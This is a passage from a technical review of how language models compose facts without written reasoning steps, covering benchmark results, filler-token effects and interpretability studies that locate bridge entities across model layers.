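Years are the bridge entity in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and countries in 166, so the overall score mostly reflects the year questions. The imbalance comes from the filter, which removes most country questions because documents about a person or a university often mention facts about the country as well.

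This also explains why two careful studies can report very different gaps for the same model. GPT-4o's gap is 49% on Khandelwal and Pavlick's pooled tasks, about 92% on all of SOCRATES, and about 15% on the SOCRATES country questions. A claim that a model can or can't do latent two-hop reasoning is hard to interpret without knowing which relations were tested.

Yang and colleagues suspect that countries are so much easier because models more often see facts about them together, or already combined, during training. That would fit the results of Zhang and colleagues, who trained small transformers on invented facts and found that the models could reliably use a fact as a second hop only if it had been used that way in training. A text that mentions "the country's anthem" without repeating the country's name gives a model this kind of practice, but writers seldom refer to a year indirectly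 and then say who won a prize that year. This explanation is a guess about training data that nobody outside the companies can inspect.

### What written steps add

GPT-4o correctly answered 92.8% of the SOCRATES questions whose hops it knew when it could write out its reasoning, compared with 7.6% when it could not. It answered almost no questions correctly without the steps but wrongly with them. The type of bridge entity also mattered much less with written steps. Yang and colleagues think the main reason for these differences is that the model writes the bridge entity down.

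Up to 2024, greater model size also helped mostly when models wrote out their steps, much as Press and colleagues had found for GPT-3. On questions whose hops both models knew, GPT-4o's latent composability was 6.7 percentage points higher than that of the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was only 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash's. With written steps, larger models and models that knew more facts had a much bigger advantage.

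Shortcuts make models look better at latent reasoning than they are. Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of relations but no safeguards against shortcuts, and scored it without removing guessable questions. Average latent composability was about three times as high as on the first dataset.

Yang and colleagues also found a few cases of composition in which they could rule out a memorised pair. They checked 557 copies of OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published all its training text in order, along with copies saved during training. For 110 questions, the model at some point knew both facts and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly in two-hop form at some stage, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. The source and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. Thirteen of 110 is a low rate,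 but it means that ordinary training can produce some latent composition even in a small model.

### Joining unrelated facts through numbers

By early 2026, newer models did much better on questions like the year-based ones that GPT-4o had failed. A dataset from January 2026 joins unrelated facts by using a number as the bridge entity. One of its questions is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86.

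Each question starts with a fact that yields a whole number. This can be an element's atomic number, a person's age at death, the number of seats a US state has in Congress or in its own legislature, or the answer to a trivia question. The next hop uses that number to pick out something else:

- the element with that atomic number
- the US state that was that number in order of joining the union
- the winner of a Nobel Prize, an acting Oscar or the Miss America contest in the year 1900 plus the number

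Further hops can look up a state's motto, flower or number of counties, or the year or day of the month a prizewinner was born. Some of these answers are also numbers that can be used in another lookup, so questions can have three or four hops. No question uses the same type of hop twice, which rules out circular questions such as asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen.

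The dataset is designed to make guessing ineffective. Each template has many possible answers and intermediate values, so always giving the most common one would be correct less than 5% of the time for either. The facts in a chain are largely unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have memorised a link between the source and the answer. The dataset's author also avoided phrases that work almost as names. For example, "the 17th US president" is so often used to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him, which would remove one hop from any question built on it.

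Two other possible causes of failure, missing knowledge and badly worded questions, were not serious problems for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly. When it could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly, with more than 95% at every number of hops.

Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7% respectively, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%, and its three-hop score is no higher than guessing could produce. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

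GPT-4's two-hop score is close to the 5.7% that GPT-4o got on the year questions in SOCRATES, many of which also use a number to find a prizewinner. The comparison is rough, because the two tests score answers differently and the new one is not limited to facts that each model knows. But it suggests that the new questions are not simply easier, and that Gemini 3 Pro's 60% reflects real progress on a type of question that earlier models nearly always got wrong.

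Accuracy falls more steeply from three hops to four than a constant failure rate would predict. If each hop after the first succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, the model would answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to Gemini's 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions. The actual four-hop score was near chance. Longer questions use a different mix of facts, which could explain part of the drop, but we would also expect a steep drop if the model were running out of layers.

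As in SOCRATES, results depend on which facts the questions use. On a subset of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The dataset's author tentatively suggests that Gemini's accuracy fell because the subset has no questions about awards, and Gemini may be unusually good at recalling award winners.

The Gemini figures also call for caution because Google does not let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. The author suppressed it by supplying the beginning of the model's answer, and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. Gemini might still have reasoned sometimes without the service returning the text. The author put the chance that something like this had seriously inflated the scores at slightly under 10%. Gemini's chance-level results on four-hop questions are evidence against it, since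 a model writing out hidden steps should have solved those too. The unusual prompt could also have lowered Gemini's scores.

### Why meaningless extra text helps

The best scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts with filler after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler is the same for every question and the model doesn't write any of it, so it contains no intermediate results. It still made a large difference:

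| | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Filler gives the model more positions, each with its own hidden states. The model can use these to do more work in parallel, for example by recalling the same fact at several positions or following up several candidates for the bridge entity. Filler can't give the model more layers to work through in sequence, because a hidden state can influence only higher layers, even at later positions.

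Repeating the question several times worked about as well as counting to 300. Counting puts most of the possible bridge numbers into the prompt, which could be why it helps, but repetition adds no new numbers. Repetition may also help for a separate reason. Attention covers only earlier text, so the model can process every word with the whole question available only from the second copy onward.

If extra positions raise accuracy this much, a shortage of layers can't be the only reason models fail. Some questions that Opus 4 gets wrong without filler must be solvable within the layers it has.

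In another experiment, the prompt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop with all the possible inputs and outputs, such as years and the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each. The model didn't have to recall any facts. It only had to find the right row in one table and use the result to find a row in the next. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

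So a model of this size has enough layers for four lookups in a row, at least when it can do them by matching text. It fails on shorter chains when it has to recall the facts. Finding a row in a table relies mostly on attention, while recalling a fact also relies heavily on the feed-forward parts of particular layers. The experiment therefore suggests that recall is the bottleneck, but it doesn't settle whether recall takes too many layers or happens in the wrong ones.

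### Combining two facts is easier than chaining them

A different kind of question needs two facts that the model can look up in parallel. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and proposed a test for 2026 in which a model adds uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly on all 128 attempts.

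In a harder test, Gao asked for the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed on all 128 attempts.

Larger sets of similar questions show the same pattern. When the answer was just the sum of two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% with repeats and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% with filler. When the answer was the element with that atomic number, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The two sets draw on slightly different facts, but that can hardly explain so large a drop. Opus 4.5 almost always names the right element when the atomic number is in the text, but it usually fails when it has had to work the number out internally.

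This bears directly on the strong claim, under which a model processes an inferred bridge entity as it would a named one. If Opus 4.5 had a number-to-element operation that worked equally well on inferred and named numbers, the last step should have lowered its accuracy very little. A possible objection is that the internal sum might be too imprecise to use. Models clearly can hold an approximate sum, since Gemini 3 Pro's answers were within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time when it added six recalled numbers. An approximate sum is useless for finding an element, because 81 gives thallium instead of lead. But Opus 4.5 gave the exact sum of two numbers in most cases, so the imprecision would have to arise on the way to the lookup and not when the model states the sum as its answer.

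### Later evidence from 2026

Gemini 3 Pro is now about a year old, and later work suggests that models have kept getting better at answering without written steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers report that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve it. A base model has finished its initial training on text but has not been trained further as an assistant. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

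*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December 2026 blog post by the pseudonymous draganover, presents further evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without written steps. This is a more optimistic picture of scaling than the one from GPT-3, where better models knew more facts but were no better at combining them. But perplexity reflects knowledge as well as reasoning, so the correlation can't show how much of the improvement comes from composition.

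Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a looped transformer, a research model that can run its middle layers a variable number of times for each token. Without written steps, its time horizon (roughly how long a person would need for the hardest tasks it can usually do) rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had used in training. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve with more passes. The extra passes seem to help the model use what it knows, since they don't let its weights store more facts.

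Time horizons cover many kinds of task, and a 37-second horizon cannot be converted into a score on two-hop questions. The January 2026 results are still the most informative on factual chains.

### What accuracy leaves open about mechanism

A correct answer could come from more than one process inside the model. Khandelwal and Pavlick found only a weak relationship across tasks (r² = 0.22) between a model's accuracy and how clearly the bridge entity appeared in its hidden states. In some tasks, the model was often right with no visible trace of the bridge entity.

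Correct answers are more informative when the model is unlikely to have memorised them. A model could have memorised that the author of *Beloved* was born in Lorain, but it's hard to believe that any text links Tesla to radon through his age at death. With 1,000 people and ten possible second hops, a model would have to memorise 10,000 such pairs. A general map from people straight to elements is no more plausible, because Tesla's only link to radon is the number 86, which the map would have to extract in some form. High accuracy on questions like these is therefore good evidence for the weak claim, that the model uses the bridge entity. It is weaker evidence for the strong claim, since a model could keep a separate copy of the fact that element 86 is radon for use when it has inferred the number.

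Wrong answers are harder to interpret. When GPT-4o fails to name the Nobel laureate from the year a person was born, it may never have identified the year. It may also have identified the year in a layer too late for the second fact to be available, or early enough but in a form that the second step couldn't use. The answer alone doesn't show which of these failures occurred, and all three disappear when the model writes the year down.

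## Where the bridge entity and the answer appear inside the model

To find out where a two-hop answer goes wrong, researchers have searched the hidden states for the bridge entity and the answer, recording the position and layer where each appears. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity usually appears first, but the order depends partly on how researchers read the hidden states. On questions with more hops, the answer sometimes seems to appear first.

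### Measuring recall of the bridge entity

In February 2024, before their study of shortcuts, Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately in LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts from Wikidata facts, covering 52 combinations of relations. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

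For the first hop, they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". The recall score is the log probability that the lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name, here "Stevie" for Stevie Wonder. They compared this score with the score for a prompt in which the phrase no longer refers to Wonder, because either the source entity was changed ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation was changed (for example, "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model didn't recall Wonder in response to the description, the original prompt would have the higher score only about half the time.

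Changing the relation is the stricter test because it keeps the word "Superstition" in the prompt, and that word might raise the score for "Stevie" whatever the prompt asks about the song.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues tested whether stronger recall of Wonder brings the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. Let p1 be the model's probabilities for the next token after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", and p2 its probabilities after the two-hop prompt. Their consistency score is

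consistency = −½H(p1, p2) − ½H(p2, p1)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution predicts the other badly. The score doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it can detect a second hop even if the model is wrong about who Wonder's mother is. They then changed the hidden state h slightly, in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

h(α) = h + α∇recall(h)

If consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero, the prompt passes the test. In a model with random weights, about half of the prompts pass.

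The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer.

| Test (chance is 50%) | 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hop, changing the source entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Only the first hop improved with model size, which would help explain why Press and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them.

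The pass rates behind these averages differ widely between relations. For prompts asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the first-hop pass rate was at least 92% in every model when the source entity changed, and the second-hop rate was at least 82%. But the number of relation combinations with a second-hop rate above 80% fell from 10 of 52 in the 7B model to 5 in the 70B model.

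Yang and colleagues also counted how often a prompt passed both tests at the same layer, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. In the 7B model, the rate peaked at 46% when they changed the source entity, about what two unrelated tests would give (0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45). So there is little sign that prompts with a successful first hop were more likely to have a successful second one.

The second-hop test also records only the direction of the change, so a prompt passes if stronger recall moves the prediction towards the one-hop answer by any amount. But the test changes one position at one layer, and a model that spreads the bridge entity over several positions could use the entity and still fail. The authors therefore regard their figures as a possible lower bound.

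### Locating each hop by position and layer

Biran and colleagues studied where in the model each hop happens. To build their 82,020 questions, they chose bridge entities with many recorded facts in Wikidata, then added one relation leading to each entity and one leading from it. A typical question is "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", which leads from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then to Yoko Ono, the answer.

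They drew two samples for each model from the questions that passed their shortcut filter. In the correct cases, the model answered both the two-hop question and its first hop correctly. In the incorrect cases, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the two-hop question wrong. They took up to 100 correct and 50 incorrect cases for each type of bridge entity, so that no type would dominate.

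For LLaMA 3 70B this produced 656 correct and 595 incorrect cases. The sampling rule fixed those numbers, so they don't measure how often the model answers such questions correctly. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives actual counts for a dataset built in the same way. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 3,538 of 10,059 English questions, or 35%, which is a compositionality gap of 65%. These were all questions whose separate hops the model knew and which it couldn't answer with part of the question missing.

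Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes at the last token of the first-hop phrase (the end of "*Imagine*") and at the last token of the prompt. They inserted each hidden state into the describing prompt at every layer in turn and sampled three continuations each time. If any continuation described the target entity, they counted that entity as present at the layer the hidden state came from. The table shows how often they found each entity in the correct cases, and the average layer at which it first appeared.

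| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, end of first-hop phrase | Bridge entity, last token | Answer, last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
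| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at the end of the first-hop phrase before the answer appears at the last token. The paper concludes that the lower layers resolve the first hop and the upper layers then use the result to resolve the second.

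The gap between the two stages is about nine of 40 layers in LLaMA 2 13B, but less than four of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. Each gap is a difference between averages over different sets of questions, because Patchscopes didn't find both entities in every case. In the 70B model, it found the bridge entity in 63% of cases and the answer in 86%. The gap therefore doesn't show that the bridge entity came first on any particular question.

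At the last token, the answer appears before the bridge entity in three of the six models, including LLaMA 3 70B (layer 30.7 for the answer, 35.2 for the bridge entity). So the last token doesn't generally hold Lennon first and Ono second. Finding the answer first is still compatible with composition, since the model could use the bridge entity at "*Imagine*" and copy its name to the last token later, or not at all.

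The bridge entity and the answer were often readable even when the model answered incorrectly. In the questions that LLaMA 3 70B got wrong, the bridge entity was readable at the end of the first-hop phrase 57% of the time, on average two layers later than in the correct cases. Four of the six models showed such a delay, so Biran and colleagues suspected that the second hop sometimes starts too late, and they tested this by back-patching. The right answer was also readable at the last token in 50% of the 70B model's incorrect cases. Either the model often computed the answer but failed to output it, or Patchscopes can find an answer that the model hadn't computed.

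The second possibility is serious because, with 80 layers and three samples for each, every hidden state in the 70B model has 240 chances to produce the right name. The layers that run after the insertion can also supply the name, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some of the tasks used to evaluate such methods, the describing model did no better with the hidden state than when it read the original text. An early Patchscopes hit may therefore mean only that the state contains enough information for the model to work out the entity.

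### How information reaches the last token

If the model identifies Lennon at "*Imagine*" but produces its answer at "is", attention has to carry information between the two positions. Biran and colleagues tested this with attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity, so the attention weight becomes zero. They blocked attention from the last token to the end of the first-hop phrase in seven consecutive layers at a time, because the transfer may happen over several layers. If the model then no longer gave the correct answer, those layers had carried information it needed.

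They combined the knockout results with two other signs of transfer: a Patchscopes reading of the bridge entity at the last token, and an attention or feed-forward update there whose top token was the bridge entity. At least one of the three signs appeared in 78 to 97% of correct cases, first at around layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA 2 13B and layer 29 of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. These pooled figures don't show how often knockout alone changed the answer. Knockout also blocks everything the last token could read from "*Imagine*", including the song's identity, which a direct map from songs to spouses would also need.

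A different intervention gives similar timing. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) ran two-hop questions through LLaMA 2 13B and replaced the hidden states at every position except the last with zeros, one layer at a time. Doing this in the early layers greatly reduced the probability of the model's answer. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was minimal from layer 25 onwards. By then, the last token's hidden state already contains the information needed from earlier positions, and the remaining computation happens at that token.

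Kim and colleagues looked for the particular attention heads responsible. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which moves information separately. They scored each head in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B by its importance on three kinds of question:

head score = importance on the first hop + importance on the two-hop question − importance on the second hop

A head that passes on an inferred bridge entity should matter for the first two kinds but not when the question already names that entity. The researchers found one pool of such heads that the models used in all five languages tested, and a mostly separate pool for each language. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with average values raised the models' loss on the correct two-hop answer 39 to 89 times as much as doing the same to random heads.

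These heads clearly matter for two-hop questions, but the evidence that they carry the bridge entity is weaker. Ranking heads by their importance on two-hop questions alone gives almost the same order as the full score (a rank correlation of 0.96). Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to check for the bridge entity in layers containing the language-specific heads, but they didn't apply this check to the shared pool.

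### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues argue that the view that models resolve the hops in sequence comes from studying mostly two-hop questions with fixed wording. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions, which have two to four hops and several natural wordings each. For each model, they kept only the questions where it answered both the full question and every separate hop correctly. They used the same Patchscopes procedure as Biran and colleagues to read the hidden states at the end of the source entity and at the last token.

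If a model works through the hops in order, the first bridge entity should appear before the final answer, and the gap should widen as the chain gets longer. In Llama 3 8B it narrowed and then reversed:

| Hops | First bridge entity, end of source entity | Answer, last token | Questions where the answer came first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 | 46% |
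| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The last column covers only the 258 two-hop, 185 three-hop and 116 four-hop questions for which Patchscopes found both entities at some layer. In more than a third of the individual two-hop questions, the answer appeared before the bridge entity, so their statement that they see no inversion on two-hop questions is true only of the averages.

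GPT-J's results are less striking. On four-hop questions, its answers appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4, though it answered only 42 of these questions correctly.

To explain the inversions, Liu and colleagues divide the broad recall in their looser picture into two kinds. In vertical recall, the feed-forward parts retrieve related facts layer by layer at a single position, such as the end of the source entity. In horizontal recall, the words accumulated so far make a later fact easier to retrieve at a later position, even if the model hasn't yet resolved the earlier hops. They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes, which for two hops is roughly

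P(e3) ≈ P(chain) × P(e2 | e1, r1) × P(e3 | e2, r2) + P(direct) × P(e3 | direct) + other routes

Suppose a model gives the chain a weight of 0.7 and the direct route a weight of 0.3. Each hop in the chain succeeds with probability 0.8, and the direct route succeeds half the time. With two hops, the chain contributes 0.7 × 0.8² ≈ 0.45 and the direct route 0.15. With four hops, the chain's contribution falls to 0.7 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.29. If the direct route stays equally reliable, its share of the total rises from about 25% to 34%, which would fit the finding that inversions are more common in longer chains.

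Liu and colleagues then tested whether early recall at the last token affects the answer. They ran each question once normally and once with random noise added to the source entity's vectors. Next they copied single internal states from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than replacing states at the source entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. Liu and colleagues describe the early recall as an "intuition-like signal" that can bias the final choice.

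In Llama 3 8B, however, replacing states at the last few tokens had much less effect than replacing those at the source entity. So the model with the clearest inversion depends least on the early signal for its answer. The answer may be readable at layer 4 without contributing much to the output.

The answer may also be readable in early layers by accident. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce near-random text from these layers, often mentioning common entities such as countries and cities, which are also common answers. They reran the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 8B remained, but in one version of the filter the difference shrank to 0.2 layers. Similarity to the question is an imperfect filter, because "France" produced by chance may resemble a question about a country as much as "France" decoded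 from the model's internal state. Counting how often Patchscopes produces other countries at the same layers would be a better check.

The choice of questions could also matter. Liu and colleagues selected questions by whether the model answered them correctly, but did not use Biran and colleagues' test of whether the model gives the same answer with the source entity removed. If a long question ends by asking for a country's official language, for example, a model might favour "English" from the wording alone. An "English" that appeared early at the last token would then be a correct guess.

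### Several candidate bridge entities at once

Shalev and colleagues propose that the model keeps several candidate bridge entities and processes them in parallel, whereas the strict chain assumes that it selects one before looking up its attribute. Their example asks for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. In the middle layers of LLaMA 2 13B, "yellow" is strongly active at the last token, but so are other colours such as "brown" and "green". The first letters of these colours later become active in a similar order.

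They tested the idea on 6,547 of Press and colleagues' celebrity questions, all of which have the person's country of birth as the bridge entity. At each layer, they used the output table to get a score for each of 117 countries at the last token. They then fitted a matrix Q to predict the model's final scores for the possible answers, such as calling codes or currencies:

answer scores ≈ Q × country scores

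Each type of question uses the same Q for every person. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average. For LLaMA 2 13B, the figure was 86% for calling codes but only 22% for the country's Russian name. On average, the middle-layer country scores predicted the final answer better than the middle-layer answer scores did.

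Q is an unusual relation map because it acts on a list of country scores instead of an entity's hidden state. It also shows how a model could avoid selecting a single bridge entity within a forward pass. If both Mexico and Spain score highly as someone's country of birth, Q can pass forward both calling codes in proportion to the countries' scores.

A model could produce the same correlation without using the countries if it separately associated each celebrity with Mexico and with Mexico's calling code. One reason Shalev and colleagues give to doubt this is that the ranking of the candidate countries carries over to their answers. In LLaMA 2 13B, the ten most active countries and their answers had a rank correlation above 0.9 for 10 of the 14 question types. The pattern was much weaker in Llama 3 8B, where only four types exceeded 0.9 and four had negative correlations, including the questions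 about capitals.

Their other reason is more convincing. They asked the same questions about 100 invented people, such as "Luna Lopez", whose birthplaces and calling codes the model can't have memorised. Matrices fitted on real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variation in the answer scores, on average. The model seems to infer some plausible countries from the name and produce answers that fit them. But it could also link a name directly to a calling code, without using a country, and they acknowledge that their statistics don't establish causation.

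They also do not test the strong claim. Shalev and colleagues fitted Q only to two-hop questions, so it describes what the model does with an inferred country, not a named one.

### Two-step tasks learned from examples

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar ordering in tasks that mostly don't chain facts. They gave four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters five examples of a two-step task, followed by a new input. One task was to find a word's antonym and capitalise it, turning "fast" into "Slow". The 15 tasks also included naming a country's capital in lower case and naming, in French, the country a river is in.

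In one experiment, researchers stopped the model from reading the examples from a chosen layer onwards. When they did this very early, the model couldn't tell what the task was. Somewhat later, it often completed only the first step and answered "slow", and later still it completed both and answered "Slow". This suggests that the model picks up the rule for the first step in lower layers than the rule for the second. The logit lens showed the answers emerging in the same order, with the intermediate answer strongest in the middle layers and the final answer overtaking it a few layers later.

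They also tested whether the model reuses the same representation of a step in different tasks, which is closer to the strong claim. They averaged the last-token hidden state over many two-step prompts and inserted it into a prompt that contained only a new input and no examples. They then measured how much of the benefit of real one-step examples this recovered:

strength = (accuracy with the inserted state − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

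At the best layer, the average strength in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.66. When the task was to find a word's antonym and capitalise it, the strength was 0.92 for antonyms and 0.24 for capitalising.

Some of the high scores could occur without a separate representation of the second step. For example, the state from the two-step task of naming the capital of the last country in a list scored 0.98 on the one-step task of naming a country's capital. These two tasks are the same when the input is a single country.

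The steps in these tasks are also easier to separate by layer than two factual relations are. Changing a word's case or translating it mostly affects the output format, so we might expect it to happen in late layers. Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with clearly different steps, and that this probably pushes the steps further apart. In a question like the one about *Imagine*, both steps are factual recall, and the upper layers may not be able to repeat what the lower layers have just done.

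### Whether the findings conflict

For two-hop questions, the two Patchscopes studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Llama 3 8B and found the same average order. The bridge entity appeared at the end of the source entity, then the answer appeared at the prompt's last token, and then the bridge entity appeared there too. Biran and colleagues found these at average layers 8.9, 13.5 and 14.3, and Liu and colleagues at 4.6, 10.1 and 11.8. Since the model and method were the same, this shift of about three or four layers shows how much the choice of questions matters. The shift is about as large as the gap between the bridge entity and the answer in Llama 3 70B.

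The findings differ more sharply at the last token. Shalev and colleagues found that countries dominate there before answers do, in models that include LLaMA 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. In the same two models, Biran and colleagues found the answer at that position slightly before the bridge entity. But the logit lens averages show which entity is strongest at each layer, while the Patchscopes figures record the first layer at which an entity can be recovered at all. An answer can be weakly present for many layers before it dominates. In LLaMA 3 70B, Patchscopes first recovered the answer at layer 30.7 on average, but the feed-forward updates did not rank the model's predicted token first until layer 68.

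The same distinction applies to the bridge entity. When Yang and colleagues changed the source entity, recall of the bridge entity at the end of the description was clearest in the last layer of the 7B model they tested. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity in the same model at around layer 9. The results differ partly because the logit lens can read the bridge entity only once it is in a form close to the model's output.

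The disagreement about longer chains and individual questions remains. The inversions in 37% of two-hop questions would be hard to reconcile with a strict chain if the readings were exact, but Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only about half of Biran and colleagues' correct cases for this model. A method that misses an entity this often will sometimes miss it in the layers where it first forms and detect it only later, which would look like an inversion. The large increase in inversions from two hops to four is harder to attribute to missed readings alone, though lucky guesses could also become more common if longer questions have more predictable answers.

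Sequential order is easier to establish in a small model trained for the purpose. In Zhang and colleagues' transformers, the logit lens showed the bridge entity clearly by layer 5 at the position of the first relation. The answer's score began to rise at the next relation's position only after that layer. Large models learn from text that they can also predict using guesses and memorised associations, so they may follow this order on some questions but not others.

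Even measuring the order perfectly would not settle the weak claim, because researchers may be able to read a bridge entity that the model does not use. Of the experiments here, the second-hop test by Yang and colleagues comes closest to settling it, because it specifically strengthens the bridge entity and checks whether the answer follows. Its pass rates were 61 to 65%, where chance is 50%. This is evidence that models use the bridge entity on some questions, but it is much weaker than the Patchscopes readings might suggest.

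## Why the second hop may come too late in the layers

Biran and colleagues think many two-hop failures occur because the model identifies the bridge entity only after the layers that store the second fact have run. A model could then fail even though it stores both facts. This explanation assumes that a model can retrieve a given fact only in certain layers, and that the first hop uses up some of those layers.

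### An example with 32 layers

Suppose a 32-layer model is given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", and that it stores its facts about songs and people in the feed-forward parts of layers 6 to 14 (the layer numbers are illustrative). If the prompt were instead the one-hop "The spouse of John Lennon is", the hidden state at "Lennon" would identify him by layer 5. All the layers that store facts come after that, so the model could retrieve Yoko Ono whichever of them stores the link between her and Lennon.

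The two-hop question goes differently:

1. By layer 5, the hidden state at the end of "*Imagine*" identifies the song.
2. Layers 6 to 9 retrieve the performer, so the state represents Lennon after layer 9.
3. Layers 10 to 14 can add facts about Lennon. If layer 12 holds the link to Ono, the model retrieves it. If only layer 7 holds it, the model can't, because layer 7 ran while the state still represented just the song.
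4. Around layer 18, attention copies the result to "is", and the remaining layers turn it into a prediction.

With a more obscure song, the model might not identify the performer until layer 15. By then the computation has passed every layer that stores facts about people, so the second hop fails no matter which of those layers holds the second fact.

Attention can also copy information too early. If it copies the state at "*Imagine*" to "is" at layer 8, before that state represents Lennon, the last token receives only information about the song. Biran and colleagues allow for both kinds of failure and for the simpler possibility that the model runs out of layers before it finishes.

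The assumption about where models store facts is probably too strict. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, measured which parts of several text models matter most for one-hop recall. In every model, they found two important groups of layers, early ones at the entity's position and middle-to-late ones at the last token. If the later group also stores facts, a late bridge entity would make the second hop less reliable but not impossible.

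### Storing a fact at two depths

If the hypothesis is right, composing facts takes extra storage. The fact that Lennon's spouse is Ono is the second hop of the *Imagine* question but the first hop of "The birthplace of the spouse of John Lennon is". The model needs this fact in a layer after the one where it identifies Lennon to answer the *Imagine* question, and in a layer before the one that stores Ono's birthplace to answer the other.

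To find the mother of someone's spouse, a model needs spouse facts in lower layers than mother facts. To find the spouse of someone's mother, it needs mother facts in lower layers than spouse facts. A model that stored each relation's facts at a single depth could answer only one of these questions. To answer both, it needs the facts for at least one of the relations at two depths.

A model with room for 10 million facts could hold only 5 million if it had to store each one twice to use it in either hop. Three-hop questions might require a third copy. Writing out the intermediate steps avoids this duplication, because each new step starts again from the bottom layer.

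Training also has to favor forming the second copy. Zhang and colleagues' small transformers usually failed to use a fact as a second hop if it had appeared in training only in one-hop form, as we would expect if the second copy never formed.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues reasoned that if the lower layers hold the missing fact, giving those layers a later hidden state should repair the failure. Their method, back-patching, works as follows:

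1. Run the question and save the hidden state at one position after some source layer.
2. Run the same question again, and put the saved state into the same position at an earlier target layer.
3. Let the rest of the pass continue as usual, and generate an answer by always choosing the most probable token.
4. Try other pairs of source and target layers, and count the question as repaired if any pair produces the right answer.

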